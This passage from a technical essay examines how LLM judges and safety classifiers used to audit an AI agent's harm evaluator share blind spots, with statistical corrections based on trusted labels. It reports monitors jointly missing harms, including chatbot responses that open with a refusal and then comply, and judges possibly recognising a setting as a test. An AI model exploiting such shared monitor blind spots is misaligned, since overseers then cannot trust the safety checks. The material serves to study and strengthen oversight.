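These judges compared the quality of answers, and the bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. A judge of harm is most likely to show the same bias when it reads a related evaluator's explanation or a related agent's reasoning. This is another reason to hide the evaluator's explanation from the judge.

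*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference within model families, even though no model judged its own answers. In its experiment, judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four. Qwen judges supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than other families' answers, while Yi judges showed almost no preference for Yi's. These differences may partly reflect answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

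Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how much support Qwen's answers received from the Qwen judge and from the other judges, and did the same for each family. Qwen and Yi then both showed a preference of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Adding human ratings of the answers did not reduce the effect. A developer who suspects that its judge favors a related evaluator should likewise keep the evaluator fixed and change the judge.

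### Why greater ability doesn't remove the problem

Two accurate judges will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

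Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them, both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to each option, and on multiple-choice questions it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to difficult questions without giving them an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this was because good models resemble good judges and deserve higher marks, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more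 accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The data don't show why, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from judging agent logs. Still, if the evaluator is a strong recent model, a developer who replaces an old judge with the best model available may get a judge whose errors are more like the evaluator's.

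Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which implies that when one was wrong, the other was too roughly 60% of the time. In the example of 100 harmful trajectories, sharing 20 of 30 misses corresponds to an error correlation of 0.52.

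A more expensive judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two models that return only probabilities with three ordinary language models, using tasks that people had already graded. One of the probability-only models was JEV, the judge from the household experiment. When JEV was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

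The more expensive models from the same vendors also repeated those errors. Sending them the uncertain cases raised accuracy to at most 1.7 percentage points above that of the best single judge, even with the most favorable thresholds.

Some of these shared "errors" may come from the human grades. On most of the tasks with graded scales, JEV and the language models graded more strictly than the people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that unwritten grading conventions could explain this. The models read the written criteria, while the people had the original benchmarks' instructions. A developer could see the same pattern if its staff share an understanding of harm that its written rules leave out.

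### A similar problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call one version of this problem incorporation bias. It occurs when the test under study is part of the reference standard, the procedure that decides who has the disease, and it makes the test look more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The study's reference standard was the decision to operate, and doctors often use the test under study to make such decisions.

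The parallel is closest when the evaluator's prediction directly influences the verdict, for example when the judge sees it. The influence is less direct when the judge was trained on the evaluator's old ratings. If the two models only share a base model, the prediction isn't part of the verdict, and a better comparison is two separate tests that tend to miss the same patients.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* works through an example of that kind. One test detects 80% of infected patients, and the reference test detects 50%. If their results are independent among infected patients, the first test detects 40 of every 50 infected patients that the reference test finds, so its measured sensitivity is the correct 80%. If their results instead have a correlation of 0.4 among these patients, the first test detects 48 of every 50, and its measured sensitivity is 96%.

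Sharing evidence can have the same effect as sharing training. Alkhattab and Bokhary's *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. Of these, 34 took their reference answers from a person reading the same image as the AI or did not make the source clear. One commercial system detected 92.3% of the lesions that readers saw in the same image, but only 47.9% of those found by a separate three-dimensional scan. A single dental X-ray shows only about a quarter of the lesions that tissue samples confirm, so neither a person nor a model can find the rest by reading it more carefully.

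An agent's log is like the X-ray in this respect, so an evaluator and a judge from different companies may both miss a harm that the log doesn't show. The parallel is weaker for finding a better reference. Dentists can examine the tissue itself, at least in cadavers, but no comparable examination can settle whether losing a consent form counts as harm.

### Judges from other developers

Choosing a judge from a different company avoids some direct links, such as training the judge on the evaluator company's own archive of ratings, but it doesn't remove all shared training. Competing companies train on much of the same public text and may use the same public preference data. They may also train on text that another company's model wrote, and they seldom disclose enough for an outsider to check.

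*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of a benchmark's questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Before looking at the data, they had also predicted that smaller open models would share more errors within a family than across families. This held on one dataset but not on another, where models of the same family shared slightly fewer errors. Model family is therefore an unreliable guide to whether two judges will make the same errors.

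The cause of the similarity among leading models is still unclear. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a form of reinforcement learning and found that their errors became slightly less correlated, so that kind of training doesn't seem to be enough to explain the similarity.

Errors were most independent between the leading models and the small open ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. But a weak judge's errors can be independent because it makes so many of its own. The small models were right about 66% of the time, so one would be a poor replacement for a leading judge. It could be more useful as a second opinion for sending some cases to a person.

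### Panels of judges

A panel reduces errors only to the extent that its members make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

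$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel.

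Established methods for weighting the votes, including one that infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Kuai and colleagues did better, gaining 3.5 points over a simple majority vote, by giving less weight to judges that shared failures with each other or with the model under review. That gain is worthwhile, but reweighting can't detect a harm that every judge missed.

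Panels may help least with safety questions. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three leading models tested by Hossain and colleagues were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68%. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models reached 71.3%.

### Two outside judges and a human check

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested JEV as a safety filter in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. JEV estimated the chance that a chatbot's response was harmful, and a stronger model could review the responses JEV was unsure about. The stronger model would never review a harmful response that JEV confidently passed. On a test set with human labels, JEV confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%).

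Two specialized safety classifiers from other developers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of those 30. If Llama Guard's errors had been independent of JEV's, it would have missed about three of them. Suppose Llama Guard were the later judge and missed only the 29 or so harmful responses that it confidently passed in this test. JEV would then appear to have confidently passed 15 of the 238 harmful responses that Llama Guard caught, or 6.3%, which is little more than half the true rate.

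Lee and colleagues also used JEV and WildGuard to train chatbots, and tracked the harm that got past the filter with two outside judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b. They counted harm in four ways: responses flagged by Qwen3Guard, by gpt-oss-120b, by both, and by at least one. The counts that combine the judges are easy to misread if the judges share errors. Suppose each judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and misses 20% of harmful ones.

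| Count a response as harmful if | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.5 | Misses, independent errors | Misses, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both judges flag it | 0.25% | 2.6% | 36% | 28% |
| either judge flags it | 9.75% | 7.4% | 4% | 12% |

Requiring both judges to agree nearly eliminates false alarms only if their errors are independent. If their errors are correlated, the two counts also move closer together, so a developer could mistake shared errors for accuracy.

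A second outside judge can still catch what the first one misses. In the runs that used WildGuard for training, Qwen3Guard found no clear increase in the harm getting past the filter. In one of those runs, gpt-oss found that this harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful prompts. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 of them unsafe.

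The outside judges also raised many false alarms. Two people labeled 200 responses from the JEV runs. Of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged and JEV had confidently passed, the final human labels marked only 13% as harmful (interval 5% to 23%). Counts based on the outside judges therefore overstated JEV's confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. A developer who treated those counts as correct would have greatly underrated JEV, although the other classifiers' shared misses would have made JEV look too good.

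The two human annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.21). Ten confidently passed responses ended up with a harmful label, though the annotators never both called the same one harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught at most one of the ten. All the models might share a blind spot, or the ten might be borderline responses that the models had reason to pass. With so few cases and such low agreement, it is hard to tell.

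### People, environment checks and known cases

People are still useful as judges because their errors are less alike. Using the same formula, Kohli found that human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. But an evaluator trained on human labels may have learned the labelers' mistakes, so those labelers would be a poor choice to check it. Reviewers who had no part in producing the training labels would be better, and they also need more evidence than the log.

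Inspecting the environment provides some of that evidence, as it did with the decoy payment card. Some checks don't need a language model. For example, a program can count the rows in a table before and after a command, and its result won't depend on how any model was trained. The program can't determine whether the missing rows mattered, but a person or a model can then judge that without having to infer the loss from the log.

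A developer can also test directly for shared misses by using cases already known to be harmful and comparing the judge's miss rate on those the evaluator missed with its miss rate on those the evaluator caught. In the example where both models miss the same 20 of 100 harmful trajectories, the judge misses 20 of the 30 that the evaluator missed, or 67%, but only 10 of the 70 that the evaluator caught, or 14%. If the misses were independent, both rates would be about 30%. The known cases should include both easy and difficult harms, so that the developer can compare cases of similar difficulty.

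These cases have to come from a source other than the judge and related models. If a related model wrote them, they may leave out the kinds of harm that neither the evaluator nor the judge can detect. Incidents discovered through a customer's complaint or a regulator's letter are especially valuable because their discovery didn't depend on a model detecting the harm.

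## Correcting scores with a small set of trusted labels

A developer can use known harmful cases to check whether an evaluator and its judge miss the same things, and can combine them with known harmless cases to correct a score based on the judge's verdicts. To do this, the developer pays for a small set of trusted labels, which come from a costly procedure that it treats as close to the truth, and compares them with the cheap judge's verdicts on the same trajectories. The differences show how far off the judge is on average, so the developer can adjust a score computed from thousands of other verdicts. This corrects only averages and doesn't reveal which of those other verdicts were wrong.

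### Correcting the harm rate

If the true rate of harm is *q*, a judge with false-alarm rate *a* and miss rate *b* labels a share *r* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q* of trajectories harmful, as the earlier distortion formula showed. Solving for *q* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat q = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}.$$

The judge in the earlier example had a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, and it flagged 575 of 10,000 actions. The corrected estimate is (0.0575 − 0.05)/0.75, or 1%, which matches the true rate.

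When harm is rare, this works only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. The estimate rises to 2.3% if the developer believes that rate is 4%, and is an impossible −0.3% if they believe it is 6%.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the estimate to model judges and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty about *a* and *b*. In their simulations, intervals based on raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The correction removed most of the bias from the win rates of six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

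Correcting two agents' scores with the same pair of error rates can reverse their ranking. Suppose agent A causes harm in 1% of its runs and agent B in 2%. The judge misses 20% of harmful runs from either agent. It wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless runs but only 4% of B's, perhaps because B describes its actions more reassuringly. The judge then flags 5.75% of A's runs and 5.52% of B's. A developer who applies A's error rates to both will estimate 1% for A and 0.7% for B, so the more harmful agent will look safer.

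Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two model judges marked two other models' answers to exam questions. For one judge on biology questions, 1 − *a* − *b* was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A value of 1 means the judge is perfect, and 0 means its verdicts carry no information about the truth. In that subject, a correction that used the same error rates for both models produced a confidently negative estimate of the difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends measuring 1 − *a* − *b* separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. Even if the two values look similar, a small remaining bias can determine the result of a close comparison.

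Error rates also differ between kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are better at recognizing explicit harm such as violence than at recognizing problems with advice in regulated fields such as finance. A developer who measured a judge's error rates mostly on violent content should not use those rates to correct its verdicts on financial agents.

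### Correcting the score of each prediction

An evaluator's Brier score needs another method, because it depends on which predictions the wrong verdicts fall on. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, replace the ordinary score with one that allows for the judge's errors. Let *S*(*p*, 1) be the score for predicting *p* when harm occurred and *S*(*p*, 0) the score when it did not. For the Brier score, these are (1 − *p*)² and *p*². The surrogate scores for a verdict of harm and a verdict of no harm are

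$$\varphi(p,1)=\frac{(1-a)\,S(p,1)-b\,S(p,0)}{1-a-b}, \qquad \varphi(p,0)=\frac{(1-b)\,S(p,0)-a\,S(p,1)}{1-a-b}.$$

To check the rule, take an action that really caused harm. The judge flags it with probability 1 − *b* and misses it with probability *b*, so its expected surrogate score is

$$(1-b)\,\varphi(p,1)+b\,\varphi(p,0)=\frac{[(1-a)(1-b)-ab]\,S(p,1)}{1-a-b}=S(p,1).$$

The terms in *S*(*p*, 0) cancel, and the expression in brackets equals 1 − *a* − *b*. For a harmless action, the same steps give

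$$a\,\varphi(p,1)+(1-a)\,\varphi(p,0)=S(p,0).$$

In both cases the expected score is the one the evaluator would have received against the truth.

Individual surrogate scores can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of an ordinary Brier score. With the same judge, a prediction of 3% scores 1.19 after a verdict of harm and −0.06 after a verdict of no harm. Over many harmless actions, 5% of which receive the wrong verdict, these scores average to the correct value of 0.0009.

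The rule also corrects the earlier comparison, in which Evaluator B, which always answered 6%, scored better against the verdicts than Evaluator A, which was always right. Their expected scores return to 0.0150 for A and 0.0172 for B. But the correction adds noise, so the developer would need about 13 times as many verdicts as true outcomes to tell the evaluators apart equally reliably.

*Replication Markets* (2020) used surrogate scoring in a project that forecast whether published studies would replicate. Many of the studies would never be repeated to check the forecasts, so the project used the participants' own predictions to estimate a stand-in for the truth and the stand-in's error rates.

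For surrogate scoring, Liu, Wang and Chen require the judge's verdict to be independent of the forecaster's information once the truth is known, so the judge's error rates must not depend on the prediction. A judge that shares training with the evaluator violates this condition, because it is more likely to miss a harm that the evaluator also missed.

The correction can then make the score less accurate. In the earlier case of 100 harmful trajectories, the evaluator and the judge each miss 30, 20 of them the same, and neither raises false alarms. Suppose the evaluator gives 3% to the harmful trajectories it misses and 90% to those it catches.

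| How the developer scores the 100 harmful trajectories | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Against the truth | 0.289 |
| Against the raw verdicts | 0.181 |
| With the surrogate rule and a 30% miss rate | 0.016 |

The 30% miss rate is correct on average but far too low for the harms that the evaluator missed. The surrogate rule attributes some misses to the judge alone and gives the evaluator credit for them, although the evaluator missed those harms too. A developer could estimate separate error rates for low and high predictions, but this would require many more trusted labels.

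### Correcting the average directly

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the judge's error rates. The developer scores all the predictions against the cheap verdicts, then scores those in a random trusted sample twice, once against the trusted label and once against the verdict. The average difference between these two scores is the correction:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S(p_i,Z_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[S(p_j,Y_j)-S(p_j,Z_j)\right].$$

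Here *Z* is the verdict, *Y* is the trusted label, *N* is the number of trajectories with verdicts, and *n* is the size of the trusted sample.

Suppose an evaluator's average Brier score is 0.040 against verdicts on 10,000 trajectories. On 400 randomly chosen trajectories with trusted labels, its score averages 0.015 higher (worse) against the trusted labels than against the verdicts, so the corrected score is 0.055. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√400, or 0.01, and the 95% margin is about 0.02. The true score is probably between 0.035 and 0.075. That range includes 0.040, so 400 trusted labels are not enough to show that the verdicts distorted the score.

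This method works even if the judge and the evaluator share training, because shared errors appear in the differences. But the random sample must be large enough to include some of those errors. If the two models miss the same harm in 0.2% of trajectories, a sample of 400 has a 45% chance of containing none of these cases. The correction would then leave out the shared misses, and the calculated margin would not reflect the omission.

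In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods for estimating averages such as a model's accuracy. They prove that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. They also examine PPI++, a version of the prediction-powered estimate that starts from the average of the trusted labels. It then adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's average verdict on all cases and its average verdict on the trusted sample. If the judge is poor, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the trusted labels.

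Their variance formulas show how many trusted labels a judge can save when harm is rare. The table gives roughly how many randomly chosen runs need trusted labels to estimate a 1% harm rate to within half a percentage point. It assumes that both judges miss 20% of harmful runs and that verdicts are cheap enough to collect as many as needed.

| Method | Judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs | Judge wrongly flags 0.1% |
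|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 13,300 | 620 |
| Prediction-powered | 7,600 | 460 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1,400 | 440 |

With the first judge, a developer would do better to ignore the verdicts than to use either of the simpler corrections, and PPI++ reduces the number of trusted labels needed by only about a tenth. With the second judge, all three corrections reduce that number by more than half.

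Lee, Zeng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Under their condition for improving on human labels alone, a judge with equal false-alarm and miss rates must be right at least 85% of the time when half the cases are positive, and more than 99% of the time when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

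A developer may only need to know whether the harm rate is above some threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a statistical test for this that combines an imperfect judge with a smaller labeled set, and compares it with a prediction-powered test. One experiment tests whether a chatbot's rate of unsafe responses is above a chosen threshold, using a dataset in which every response already has a safety label.

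### Where trusted labels come from

Observed damage is the most direct source of trusted labels. A missing table or a customer's complaint can establish harm without anyone judging the agent's log. But the lack of a complaint doesn't establish that an action was harmless, so these cases are better for measuring the judge's miss rate than its false-alarm rate. Even the miss rate may come out too low, because harm that people notice may be easier for a judge to find.

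A blinded human panel, set up as described earlier, can label a random sample of runs, including ones that seemed uneventful. In a small example from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labeled 185 chatbot responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the model judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed closely on which responses were unsafe (kappa = 0.86). The study deliberately included extra unsafe responses, and a developer who did the same would need to weight the labels before estimating an overall harm rate.

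In the same study, a second model judge from another company rescored 250 responses. The two judges agreed on 95% of them, but the kappa was only 0.67, because most responses were safe, so the judges would have agreed on about 85% by chance.

A panel's errors carry over into the correction. If the panel wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, a developer who treats its labels as true will estimate a harm rate of 2% when the real rate is 1%. The result also depends on the rule for settling disagreements. In the earlier test of JEV as a safety filter, Lee and colleagues used one designated annotator's answer for the 29 responses on which the two people disagreed. If they had required both people to call a response harmful, none of JEV's ten confident misses would have counted as harmful.

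GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, could be a useful second judge for cases that JEV is unsure about, but it would be a poor substitute for the panel as a source of trusted labels where both models may be wrong. Among the responses that JEV was unsure about, it caught eight of the nine that people had labeled harmful, though it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. But, as described earlier, it missed nearly all the harm that JEV had confidently passed.

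A developer can also construct cases with a known answer. For example, it could make two copies of a database in which one table is the only source of some records, then keep a complete backup of that table for only one copy. It could record what happens when an agent deletes the table in each copy, knowing that only the deletion without a backup destroyed the records. The developer can create hundreds of harmful examples this way without waiting for real incidents.

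Constructed cases work with some corrections but not others. Suppose half of the trusted cases are harmful, compared with 1% of real runs, and the judge has its usual error rates of 5% on harmless cases and 20% on harmful ones. On this trusted set, the judge underestimates the share of harmful cases by 7.5 percentage points. Adding that difference to the 5.75% of real runs that the judge labels harmful gives a prediction-powered estimate of 13.25%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate still matches the true rate of 1%, because it uses only the judge's error rates among harmful and harmless cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues confirm this advantage of the Rogan–Gladen method in simulations where only the share of positive cases differs between the trusted set and the real data.

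The advantage disappears if the judge makes different errors on constructed cases. A planted mistake may be more obvious than a real one, and the judge may recognize the setting as a test. Constructed harms are also of limited help in estimating the overall harm rate, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms. For the judge with a 5% false-alarm rate, the most efficient trusted set would contain about 54 harmless cases for every harmful one. Constructed harms are more useful for measuring how often the judge and the evaluator miss harm.

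### How many labels rare harm requires

When a developer measures an evaluator's recall, the number of harmful cases matters more than the total number of labels. Measuring a recall of 70% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 harmful cases.

| True harm rate | Random runs needed to find about 80 harmful ones |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 |
| 1% | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 |

In the FutureSearch test described earlier, the expert needed 13 minutes per question. At that speed, 8,000 labels would take more than 1,700 hours. If 0.1% of runs are harmful, the developer would have to review about 3,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful run.

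The developer can reduce this number by sampling more heavily from risky groups and using the weights explained earlier for unflagged runs. If deletions make up 5% of runs but cause half the harm, and the overall harm rate is 1%, then 10% of deletions are harmful. The developer can find about 80 harmful deletions by labeling 800. It still needs labels from the other 95% of runs, where the harm rate is about 0.5%, because the evaluator may be much worse at recognizing harm in those runs.

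### Inferring the truth from several judges

Comparing several judges' verdicts can sometimes reveal each judge's error rates without any trusted labels. Latent-class models, of which the Dawid–Skene model is the best known, treat the true label as a hidden category that explains the pattern of votes. A common way to fit the Dawid–Skene model starts with the majority vote, estimates each judge's error rates against it, and uses those rates to recalculate how likely each case is to be harmful. It then updates the error rates using these probabilities and repeats until the results settle.

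Liu and Chen show why judges' error rates can be estimated from how often the judges agree. Suppose 10% of runs are harmful, and three judges make errors independently at the usual rates, flagging 5% of harmless runs and missing 20% of harmful ones. Each judge flags 12.5% of the runs, any two judges both flag 6.6%, and all three flag 5.1%. Those three figures are enough to recover the harm rate and the two error rates, provided the developer knows whether harmful or harmless runs are more common. Otherwise, the same votes could also come from a set of runs in which 90% are harmful and the judges are usually wrong.

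The calculation depends on the judges making independent errors. If the three judges are copies of one model, all three flag the same 12.5% of runs. The latent-class model then estimates that the judges are perfectly accurate and that the harm rate is 12.5%. In fact, the judges miss a fifth of the harmful runs, and 36% of the runs they flag are harmless.

Partial dependence is harder to notice. Suppose 1% of runs are harmful and no judge can detect the harm in a fifth of them. Each judge independently catches 87.5% of the remaining harmful runs and raises no false alarms, so its true miss rate is 30%. The model will estimate a harm rate of 0.8% and a miss rate of 12.5%, because the undetectable harms get the same votes as harmless runs. Adding judges with the same blind spot would not expose the error, because their votes would fit the wrong estimates equally well.

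A developer can model dependence between judges, for instance by treating some harms as harder to judge than others or by grouping judges that share a base model. But different assumptions about dependence can fit the same votes and imply different harm rates. This ambiguity is probably one reason why inferring error rates from votes helped so little with Kohli's panel of nine models. Trusted labels from outside the group of judges are the most direct way to choose between the assumptions.

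### Recording verdicts as claims

How a developer stores verdicts affects whether it can correct them later. In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues separate the record that someone claimed *x* from the statement *x* itself. Most ordinary sources enter the training data as claims, with details such as the source and date. Bengio and colleagues label a statement as fact only if it comes from a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. The training data can also include *x* as a hypothesis whose probability the Predictor has to estimate.

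Bengio and colleagues do not apply this rule to later verdicts, so its use here is an inference from their design. For the database command, the developer would record which judge labeled the deletion harmful, along with the judge's version, the date, the standard of harm and the evidence it was given. The developer would treat the number of deleted rows as a fact, because a program can count them, but would still treat the claim that the deletion caused harm as a hypothesis.

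Storing each claim with its source prevents the developer from counting related verdicts as separate evidence. If 1% of actions are harmful, one verdict of harm from the usual judge raises the probability that an action is harmful to 14%. A second verdict of harm raises it to 72% if the judges' errors are independent, but leaves it at 14% if the second judge is a copy of the first. A developer that stores only the label "harmful" can't tell these cases apart. Keeping the claims and sources also lets the developer recalculate the probability when new trusted labels show that a judge was less reliable than it seemed.

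### Checking predictions that have no outcome

Some predictions will never have a trusted outcome, including those about actions a guardrail blocked. A developer can still check whether an evaluator's answers contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasts with ten rules of probability. For example, the chances of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the answer.

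For the database command, suppose the evaluator gives a 3% chance of harm. Asked separately, it gives a 15% chance that the table holds the only copies of something important. It puts the chance of harm at 40% if so and 1% if not. Those answers imply an overall risk of

$$0.15\times0.40+0.85\times0.01=6.85\%.$$

At least one of the four answers must be wrong. The contradiction matters because 6.85% is above the company's 5% limit and 3% is below it.

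Paleka and colleagues measure how much a forecaster's answers contradict each other by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. This measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%, so it suits cases where harm is rare. If an evaluator gives harm a 0.1% chance and no harm a 97% chance, the measure is about 0.020. If the answers are 50% and 47.1%, which have the same total, it is only 0.0008.

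They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions with known answers. The best check tested whether the chance of two events both happening equaled the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Forecasters who violated this rule less also had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. The simple check on opposites was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 for the same two sets. The study tested a limited set of models that are now old, and part of the correlation arose because better models were both more consistent and more accurate.

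When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably do better on other checks or predict real outcomes more accurately. A developer should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing.

A forecaster can also pass the checks by giving uninformative answers. Answering 50% to everything satisfies several of them. An evaluator that always puts the chance of harm at 0% and the chance of no harm at 100% breaks none of the rules, so a developer still needs cases of known harm to detect such an evaluator.
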